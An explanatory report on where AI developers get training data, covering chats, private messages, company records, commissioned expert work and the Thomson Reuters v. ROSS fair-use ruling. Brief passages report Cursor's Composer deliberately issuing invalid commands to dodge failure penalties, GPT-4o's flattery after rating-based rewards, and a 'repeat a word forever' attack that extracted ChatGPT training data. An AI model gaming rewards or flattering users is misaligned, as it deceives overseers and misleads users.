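The text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. In early October 2026 its political groups were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

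### Private messages

Private messages would be a far larger source than public posts, since people send each other about 260 trillion tokens a year through Meta's apps alone. Meta says it does not train on messages between friends and family. In March 2026 it added an exception for messages that someone in the chat shares with its AI, so one member of a group can make the others' messages available for training.

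Encryption makes it harder for Meta to start training on private messages. WhatsApp has used end-to-end encryption since 2016, and Messenger began doing so by default in December 2023, so normally only the people in a conversation can read it. Villalobos and colleagues did not list this among their reasons, but it means Meta doesn't have the text of most messages its apps carry. Email providers, by contrast, can usually read their users' mail. When a rumour spread in November 2025 that Google was training Gemini on people's mail, the company said it did not use Gmail content for that purpose.

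AI agents have opened another route to private messages. An agent is an assistant that can act for its user, for example by reading and answering email. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts, and it sees messages after the app has decrypted them. It can also connect to services owned by several companies, so its developer could collect messages from rival platforms without any agreement between the owners. This greatly weakens the forecasters' point about rival owners.

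The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, says that several unnamed global technology companies had planned to train models on data that their agents took from private message services. The companies have now committed not to train on this data. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people who write to an agent's user usually have no idea that an agent is reading their messages.

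X had already trained on data that its agent, Grok Bot, gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites Politico. The company paused this training in November after the same Irish regulator asked it to.

The commitments are good evidence for the legal part of the 2024 prediction, because the companies could use private messages and wanted to, and a regulator stopped them. But the Irish regulator's authority covers only Europe. In a country with weaker privacy law, the main constraints on a developer would be its own promises and its reputation.

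### Chats with assistants

OpenAI receives ChatGPT conversations directly from users rather than from another company. OpenAI and Google have trained on consumer chats by default for years. Until Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it trained on these chats only when users sent feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. Users had until early October to accept the new terms and decide whether to allow training. The terms also covered sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, if the user had a consumer account.

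The table shows the main consumer terms as they stood in late 2025.

| Service | Training on chats | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| Gemini | On by default for adults | 18 months by default, but up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Claude | Users choose, with the switch preset to on | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |

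Anthropic explained the five-year period by saying that models take a long time to develop and that consistent data across that period makes them more reliable. It also said that it filters or disguises sensitive data and that chats help it detect misuse. Critics objected to the pop-up, in which a large "Accept" button stood above a much smaller switch that was already on.

If a ChatGPT user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has turned training off. Courts can also require a company to keep data longer than its policy says. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted, and it could not resume normal deletion until late September.

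OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not by default train on what companies send through their business products or APIs. OpenAI stopped using API data by default in March 2023. Few companies would let staff paste contracts or source code into a tool whose maker might train on them, and Samsung restricted the use of chatbots that spring after engineers had put confidential code into ChatGPT. The exclusion keeps some of the most skilled work that passes through AI developers' systems out of their training data.

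In March 2026 GitHub, a Microsoft company, announced a change similar to Anthropic's. From April 24 it would train on the prompts, suggestions and surrounding code of people with individual subscriptions to its Copilot coding assistant, unless they opted out. It exempted business and enterprise customers. GitHub said it had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and that programmers then accepted more of the model's suggestions.

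### How much people write to ChatGPT

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the text involved. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, reports that users on consumer plans were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. For length, the estimate uses LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations in which the average user message has about 70 tokens. Assuming that ChatGPT users write messages of the same length and that the weekly number stays constant for a year:

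18 billion messages × 52 weeks × 70 tokens ≈ 66 trillion tokens a year

The text that ChatGPT's users supply in a year is about 13% of the text on the indexed web and more than three times the best estimate for all books. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people paid to write all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. ChatGPT's users, who are not paid and in some cases pay for the service, supply about three quarters as many words.

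The length of a message is the weakest assumption. In another public collection, WildChat, user messages average nearly 300 tokens, which would bring the total to about 280 trillion. That average probably includes a lot of pasted text, such as articles and code, which developers may already have. Many other messages are short and similar to one another. If a developer kept only a tenth of the estimated 66 trillion tokens, as in the strictest filtering of web pages, 6.6 trillion would remain. The estimate also excludes growth in use since July 2025, other companies' assistants, and the replies, which are longer than users' messages but written by a model.

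Even if none were discarded, a year of these messages would postpone the shortage of text by only seven weeks if datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year. But each company receives its own new supply every year. The privacy risk is a better explanation than the volume for why companies don't add every chat to their pretraining data. None discloses how much chat data it adds.

### Learning from what users accept

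The uses that companies have described in detail are mostly in post-training, where a small amount of data can make a large difference. A chat contains evidence of what the user wanted, because the user may rate an answer, ask for another, correct a mistake or leave. The signals are clearer in a coding tool, where the programmer accepts, edits or deletes a suggestion. Developers can turn these reactions into rewards and train the model to increase them.

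OpenAI showed in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that a small amount of data can improve a model's answers. It collected prompts that customers had typed into a test page, and hired people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. The three stages of training used about 77,000 prompts in total, including some written by the hired staff. People preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Customers supplied only prompts, but without these OpenAI would have had to guess what people wanted to ask.

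Cursor, a tool for writing code, has published one of the clearest measurements of a gain from users' own reactions. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with one key. The company described in September 2025 how it trained the feature on these decisions. In its example, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

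0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it makes only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor released new versions to users several times a day, because the method works properly only if users are reacting to the version being trained. The feature was handling over 400 million requests a day, so releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next step took at most two hours.

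The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had learned when not to make a suggestion, so programmers had fewer bad ones to dismiss. This helps users, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at programming.

In March 2026 Cursor reported applying the same idea to Composer, its model for longer tasks, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing the work. When it was likely to fail a task, it sometimes issued an invalid command on purpose, because the training software ignored such cases instead of penalising them,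 and Cursor had to start counting them as failures.

Users' approval can also be a poor guide to what is good for them, so developers have to decide how far to trust ratings, however many they collect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

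### Memorised data and consent by default

The most serious objection is that a model may repeat something private to a stranger. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

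Both experiments recovered text from the web rather than from chats. Models are also much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, which few private conversations do. Companies say they remove identifying details before training and filter the models' answers afterwards. These measures reduce the risk, but a medical history can identify someone in a small town even without a name, and automatic filters are not good at recognising such cases.

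A second dispute is whether leaving a setting on by default counts as permission. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. They recommended that companies ask users first. Meta says it notified its users, made it easy to object and was more open than many competitors. It also noted that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, which supports its complaint of unequal treatment but doesn't show that users agreed.

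The large chatbot companies do not seem to have published how many people opt out. In a survey of 1,000 German Meta users, commissioned by noyb in 2025, only 7% wanted the company to use their data for AI. Many of the rest probably did not file an objection, because Meta would have had little reason to start using the data if nearly all of them had. About half of Cursor's users have a privacy mode turned on that keeps their code out of training. Cursor asks new users about privacy and turns the mode on automatically for business teams. Programmers probably care more about this than most people, so the share is likely lower at most other services.

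Opting out does more to protect individual users than to limit the supply of training data. If half of ChatGPT's users opted out, the remaining users' messages would still total 33 trillion tokens a year. The loss would matter even less for post-training, because those users would still send more ratings and corrections in a day than the number of prompts InstructGPT's developers had.

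## Company records and work commissioned for training

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't normally train on what their business customers send them. Companies also hold much more data that they never send to an AI assistant, such as insurance claims, repair logs and messages in which staff argue about what to do. Neema Raphael of Goldman Sachs expected this "trapped enterprise data" to make up for the web's training data having been used up.

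In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), Will DePue argued that developers should collect data on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. He had recently left OpenAI, according to MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*. In his view, most useful information exists only inside organisations or in people's heads. He thinks models would already be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had as much data on those tasks as they have on programming.

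Programming may make the case for private records look stronger than it is. Programmers put an unusual amount of their work online, but they can also check code by running it, and legal advice can't be tested that way. Some of the gap between models' performance in programming and in law might remain even if every law firm shared its files for training.

### Why owners keep their records

Much of the data a company holds is about other people or organizations. Hospitals and banks owe confidentiality to their patients and account holders, and a consultancy may be allowed to use a client's spreadsheet for only one project. These companies often can't sell such records for training.

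Companies also have a competitive reason to withhold their records. An insurer that let a developer train a general model on its claims decisions would be helping every rival that bought access to the model. A reader who replied to DePue expected most large companies to insist that AI suppliers keep none of their data, and to change supplier if they suspected that data was being kept. The same reader pointed out that owners ask more for their records as scarcity makes them more valuable.

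DePue concedes that companies will resist. His suggestions include buying whole companies, running some at a loss for the data they produce, and persuading important firms to keep their old files even if no one has yet agreed to buy those files.

### Records that have changed hands

A company that has closed can license its records without worrying about rivals. TechSpot reports that SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, opened a marketplace called Asset Hub where founders can license source code, emails, documents and Slack messages. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* puts the price of a company's records at up to $100,000. Futurism's *Whale Fall* adds that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders. That averages little more than $10,000 a deal, so six-figure sales must be rare. All three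 articles rely on a single Forbes report, and the number of deals comes from SimpleClosure's chief executive.

The articles don't give the amount of text, but an older collection of emails from the energy company Enron gives a rough idea of the scale. A US regulator published the emails of about 150 employees after the company collapsed, and the copy in the Pile contains roughly 240 million tokens. If 100 start-ups each supplied that much, the total would be 24 billion tokens, or 0.005% of the text on the indexed web.

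A failed company's records may be good enough for training agents, although Futurism questions whether they are a good source for learning business. A failing company still answers customers, books travel and looks for lost files, and developers mostly want agents to learn this kind of routine work. A bigger difficulty is that the founder sells messages written by former employees, who may never find out. SimpleClosure says it anonymises the records first.

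OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI have also asked contractors to upload work from past jobs, including the instructions they received and the file they produced in response. The only original source is again a WIRED report, which Hills' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* dates to January 9, 2026. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, OpenAI gave contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove private details. Storyboard18 reports lawyers' doubts about letting contractors decide what was confidential. An employer usually owns what its staff write, so a contractor may have no right to share a file even after carefully removing private details.

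Outlook Business mentions that OpenAI wanted the files for both training and testing, while Hills mentions only testing. If they were only for testing, they add nothing to the supply of training data, because a developer has to keep test material out of training for the scores to be valid.

Holmes and Mann, in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*, name three developers that get training data from their own staff. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI asked more than 200 employees to film themselves talking, to train Grok to interpret facial expressions. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to record clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. An employer needs no licence for work it already owns, and a recording of someone moving between a spreadsheet and an inbox shows steps that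 the finished document leaves out. But even a large technology company employs few nurses or insurance adjusters, so it can collect little data about their work this way.

### Companies that train their own models

Most known partnerships with hospitals and banks leave the records where they are. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes one at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The hospital worked with the data company Snorkel AI on a model that finds patients whose cancer is HER2-positive, meaning that it makes too much of a particular protein. Specialists wrote eight rules for sorting medical records and revised them against 3,200 records experts had labelled by hand. The rules let a few specialists label far more records than they could have read. The finished model classified 93% of cases correctly, and the hospital uses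 it to find candidates for clinical trials.

In 2023, NYU Langone, another New York hospital group, published a larger example, a model trained on 7.25 million of its clinical notes (about 4.1 billion words) to predict outcomes such as which patients would soon be readmitted. Bloomberg trained a financial model the same year on 363 billion tokens of financial text, but only about 5 billion came from its own writing, and most of the rest came from the web. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did better on several of the same financial tests.

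Each organisation's own text therefore came to about 5 billion tokens, half the estimated size of The New York Times archive. A thousand such collections would hold 1% as much text as the indexed web. The largest companies may have more text, but these figures suggest that most company archives are valuable for what they describe rather than for their size.

Companies now usually start from a model someone else has trained. Brendan Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that a business can adapt a capable open model with a fraction of the resources a leading laboratory needs. His company, Mercor, sells the data and tests for doing this, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, has its own model, Koa. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* links to an argument that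 Koa's real protection against competitors is the customer data behind it.

A company that trains its own model benefits from its records without giving them to competitors, so more companies are likely to do this. But a general model learns nothing from data that stays inside Salesforce or a hospital. The prediction that company data would replace the web as a source of training data depends on owners sharing it, which they have mostly avoided so far.

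### From finding data to making it

Laboratories that can't buy a profession's records can hire members of the profession. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models of the kind junior bankers make. Work like this usually goes through several steps:

1. An expert writes a problem based on real practice and supplies the documents needed to solve it.
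2. The expert writes a solution, or corrects one that a model has attempted.
3. The expert lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each item is worth. A tax problem might give five points for the right total and take away three for citing a repealed law.
4. The model attempts the problem many times, and a second model marks each attempt against the list.
5. The training software treats the marks as rewards and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

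Office work often consists of actions in software, which a written answer can't capture. Suppliers therefore build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo describes start-ups making fake copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. The supplier fills the copy with invented customers and sets a task, such as refunding a late order. Afterwards a program checks whether the right customer got the right amount and nothing else changed. The environment then resets, so mistakes don't carry over to the next attempt.

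Messages from closed companies are useful for training because invented inboxes tend to be too tidy. Foody distinguishes between knowing how a task is done and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems and rules. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business programs. Such copies can teach the general task, but only an employer can supply its own rules.

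### What the laboratories spend

DePue estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, excluding in-house work. That is roughly 17 times the known sales of news, academic and forum text. He gives no breakdown, but the suppliers' revenues make the figure plausible. Reuters reported that Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and Scale AI had about $870 million.

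Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and that 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from companies that build general models. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June. June alone therefore brought in about $167 million, over a quarter of the half-year total. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

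EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That is more than DePue thinks the whole industry pays data suppliers in a year. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on training environments.

DePue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, because he considers data as important as computation and thinks budgets will come to reflect this. He also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but tenfold growth from $7 billion would reach only $70 billion. To reach $100 billion, spending would have to almost double every year. Laboratories could have the money. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports OpenAI's latest forecast of its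 total computing bill, and a tenth of that would be $86 billion, though spread over several years. It is less clear that laboratories would want to spend that much on data, since equally important inputs can differ in cost, as flour and water do for a bakery.

Mercor told investors to expect annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, a pace of doubling every year. It reportedly expects AI start-ups and large companies to bring in more of its revenue than the makers of general models by 2028, and the model makers' share to fall below a third by 2030. Its plan therefore depends largely on companies training and testing models for themselves.

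Palazzolo doubts that the boom will last, because a laboratory can easily try another supplier. Suppliers also pose a confidentiality risk, because they learn what each laboratory is trying to teach its models. Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of a security breach in March 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

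### How little text the money buys

Villalobos and colleagues imagined paying 10 million people to type text for training, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Each would have to write 7 million words a year, which means typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year. Together they would produce 87.5 trillion tokens in a year, enough to delay the shortage of training data by about nine weeks if datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year.

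Experts write more slowly and cost more. Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid an average of about $85 an hour. Suppose that suppliers pay contractors two thirds of the $7 billion at that rate, and that an hour's work yields 500 words worth keeping:

$7 billion × ⅔ ÷ $85 × 500 words ÷ 0.8 words per token ≈ 34 billion tokens a year

| Way of getting text | Tokens | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
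| 10 million typists for a year, at $300 billion | 87.5 trillion | $3,400 |
| A HarperCollins title for three years | 138,000 | $36,000 |
| Experts, at the industry's current spending | 34 billion a year | About $200,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate, because some of the money pays for software and for judging answers, not writing them. Even if experts wrote ten times as much, a year's output would be less than 0.1% of the text on the indexed web. At $85 an hour, the 10 million typists would cost about $2.5 trillion a year. Commissioned text can't replace the web as bulk material for pretraining, and the laboratories evidently aren't buying it for that.

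### Why a small set can be worth buying

An expert's problem can generate far more training text than it contains. A model may attempt a 500-word problem thousands of times, and each attempt may run to thousands of tokens, so the model writes most of the text it learns from. According to DeepSeek's published training details, R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, trained for about 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each. At several thousand tokens each, those roughly 5 million attempts would total tens of billions of tokens, far fewer than the trillions in the estimate that Epoch AI cites for R1.

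Laboratories also keep buying tasks because models need harder ones as they improve. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or fails every time, all the attempts earn the same reward and the training software has nothing to reinforce. Useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time. DePue writes that laboratories are already running short of hard tasks.

Several experiments have measured the effect of small training sets. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen question-and-answer examples, 250 of which they wrote themselves. Judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. When the researchers added 30 example conversations, the share of excellent replies in longer conversations rose from 45% to 76%. The researchers suggested that the model had learned nearly everything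 in pretraining and needed only to be shown how to answer. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a small set could teach a model professional methods that were never on the web.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to judge about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a second model to imitate their judgements. When that model chose the best of many attempted solutions, its choice was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a similar model trained only on whether final answers were right. The labels improved the choice among solutions but did not improve the model that wrote the solutions.

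*SWE-Gym* (2024) built a training environment by turning 2,438 real programming problems into tasks with automatic tests. A 32-billion-parameter model was then trained on fewer than 500 recordings of successful attempts, and the model's success rate on a separate set of programming problems rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. More capable models had made the recordings, so part of the gain came from imitating those models.

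These experiments support paying high prices for some data, but they involved models much weaker than those of 2026. None compared paying for experts' work with spending the same money on more computation, the comparison a buyer would most want.

DePue also makes an economic argument, comparing a job to the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising the rate to 99% a step brings this to 82%. A dataset that fixes a few rare mistakes could therefore be worth much more to a laboratory than its size suggests, provided that someone would pay for a finished job but not for a mostly finished one.

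Many jobs are left to cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* collected 29 sets of AI tests and found that they meaningfully covered only 208 of 923 occupations. They covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells tests and chose which sets to count, and a lack of tests doesn't prove a lack of training data. Still, the unevenness fits DePue's observation that models are best where data is plentiful.

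### China's national datasets

China has made the same idea public policy. In June 2026 its National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated datasets for AI training by 2028, covering manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, connects the plan to a shortage of Chinese text, which makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with almost half for English. The 1.3% figure comes from W3Techs, which counts websites rather than words, so it probably understates how much Chinese is online. Much Chinese writing is also inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers.

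The state has an advantage over a private buyer because it already controls many of the hospitals, banks and energy companies whose records it wants. In October 2026, 姚's newspaper published the announcement of a state-owned National Data Group. DePue worries that a government with this much control could collect data across a whole economy faster than American companies can negotiate for it.

Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that the country had built more than 35,000 high-quality datasets totalling over 400 petabytes. At four bytes a token, 400 petabytes of text would be about 200 times as much as the indexed web contains, so most of the data must be images, video and machine readings. It is unknown how much a language model could learn from it, and developers may not want all the files that a ministry has validated.

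Chinese developers may eventually buy training data from the same suppliers as American ones. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese developers.

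## What rulings and crawler blocks have done to the supply

Developers could lose more text from the public web than they could gain from commissioned work and company records. In a 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI's researchers expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume of data, but thought it could deprive developers of some of the best sources. Developers can lose text when a court forbids training on it or when a website blocks the crawlers that collect it. So far, website blocks have removed far more text from the supply than court rulings have.

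### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a small amount of material, headnotes from Thomson Reuters' legal research service, Westlaw. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a judge's opinion, written by Westlaw's editors. Each one appears above the opinion and links to the passage it is based on. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

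Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from past opinions. They had about ten million opinions but lacked examples of questions matched with good and bad answers to teach the software what makes a passage relevant. ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because the two companies were competitors (Bibas, 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

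ROSS then hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo asked a legal question and gave four to six passages in reply, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS therefore got the wording of Westlaw's editors and also their judgement about which passage supports which point of law. Developers now commission the same kind of labelled examples from experts.

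Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the next year, citing the cost of the case. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left fair use to a jury, then changed his mind before the trial. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the underlying opinions, and found that ROSS had copied 2,243 of them so obviously that no reasonable jury could disagree. Westlaw tells its editors to keep a headnote under 800 characters where possible, so the 2,243 probably total less than half a million tokens, about the length of three books.

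The appeals court upheld his decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The appeals court did not agree with the lower court on every fair use factor.

| Factor | District court, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
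|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Favours | Slightly favours |
| Amount copied | Favours | Against |
| Effect on the market | Against | Against |

ROSS mainly argued that it used the headnotes for a different purpose than Westlaw, which shows them to lawyers, while ROSS turned them into numbers for training and never showed them to anyone. The judges accepted that this intermediate step might be a slight difference, but they compared the purposes of the two finished products. Both help researchers find relevant law, so the judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

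ROSS relied on earlier rulings that let programmers copy software to make other software work with it. Those programmers had to copy the rest of the software to reach the parts they were entitled to use, but ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". It also distinguished the case from Google's scanning of library books, which produced a search tool that could send readers to buy the books, whereas ROSS wanted its customers to leave Westlaw.

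ROSS pointed out that it had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That share matches the 21,787 headnotes Thomson Reuters had accused it of copying, about ten times the 2,243 in the ruling. Bibas had decided the factor on the amount copied for ROSS because no headnote reached the public. The appeals judges treated each headnote as a complete work and found that ROSS had not needed it.

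The evidence of market harm was unusually clear. ROSS advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Brinsa adds that ROSS had tried to access Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that doing so broke the terms of service. The court said the attempt counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

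### How far the ruling reaches

The opinion states that ROSS's product was not generative AI, because it returned passages that judges had written and created no new text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court emphasized this point, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, wants the court's reasoning applied to generative AI, as the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes clear. The group's earlier *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use* called the 2025 decision "a clear rejection" of fair use for AI training, but acknowledged that the technology was different. The court's method does give developers reason to worry. If judges focus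 on what the product is for, they can compare a chatbot that summarises the morning's news with a newspaper, regardless of how training processed the articles.

The Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to be widely available, thinks the case was wrongly decided from the start. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it says the court did fair use a disservice and misunderstood merger. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of a fact or an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Bibas had rejected this defence because there are many ways to state a point of law. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), the group objected that the headnotes it could see were either copied from the opinions or basic paraphrases of them. If a slight rewording defeats merger, the doctrine can hardly ever apply, because almost any sentence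 can be reworded.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, also criticised Bibas for passing over comparable cases in which courts had found fair use. The Third Circuit addressed at least some of these cases, and it was more cautious than Bibas about originality. Bibas had written that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion was original, comparing the choice of text to a sculptor's choice of what marble to cut away. The Third Circuit left that question open because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

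Both groups may be overstating the effect on the large developers. The decision binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but the main cases over chatbots are in New York and California. Supporters of Thomson Reuters also made the same distinction as the court. Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, backed the company but distinguished its case from the rulings for Anthropic and Meta, arguing that a language model has countless uses and ROSS's product had one. Thomson Reuters also acknowledged that such copying might be fair in other cases, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

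The ruling is more dangerous for a company that trains a specialised product on a rival's expert material, such as a medical reference tool trained on another publisher's medical reference. Such datasets are small, carefully made and hard to replace. Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case* also describes the argument that publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely. The incentive problem is real, although ROSS could answer that Westlaw's editors also needed free access to the judges' writing.

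### Whether a licensing market counts against fair use

Bibas found a second kind of market harm, which could matter far beyond legal research. He wrote that data for training legal AI was an obvious potential market for Westlaw's content, and that an effect on this market was enough even if Thomson Reuters had never sold such data. The argument has four steps:

1. The fourth factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones, including those that creators would normally develop or license others to develop.
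2. A market for training licences exists or is likely to develop.
3. A developer that copies without paying takes away a sale in that market. If every developer did the same, nobody would buy a licence.
4. Unlicensed training therefore harms a potential market for the work, which weighs against fair use.

Critics say the third step is circular, because an unpaid fee is a loss only if the owner was entitled to charge it, and that is the question the court has to answer. Judge Chhabria accepted this objection in the case against Meta. Judge Alsup also refused to count lost training fees in the case against Anthropic.

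Aistars and colleagues reply that courts solved this problem decades ago by counting only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". They cite the case of Faith Ringgold, an artist whose quilt appeared in a television programme without her permission. She could show that people licensed art for film and television because someone had asked her for such a licence, which she had refused. Her loss was the customary price in that market, which existed independently of the defendant. In a later case, the company TVEyes sold clips of Fox News to subscribers, and its commercial success was evidence that buyers would pay for a licensed service.

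They also argue that an owner doesn't have to sell. When a publisher brought out a trivia book about the television series *Seinfeld*, the court held that the show's producers were entitled to stay out of the market for such books. On that view, Thomson Reuters could refuse ROSS a licence and still complain about the lost market.

The reply makes the argument less circular but doesn't fully remove the circularity. An owner can still create evidence of a market by charging for a use that might have been free, because cautious buyers will pay to avoid a lawsuit. The appeals court in New York addressed this in 2006, in a case about a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced small images of the band's concert posters. The court held that owners can't take over the market for a transformative use simply by offering licences for it. In a 2014 case about searching scanned library books, the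 same court counted lost licence fees as harm only where the use substituted for the original.

The fourth step therefore depends on the first factor. The lost fees probably don't count if training a chatbot is transformative, but they probably do if it is more like what ROSS did. Judge Stein has to apply all of these New York precedents, including the ones about the quilt and the television clips, in The New York Times's case against OpenAI. The publishers have better authority for their licensing argument than the authors had in California, but they still have to win the argument about purpose.

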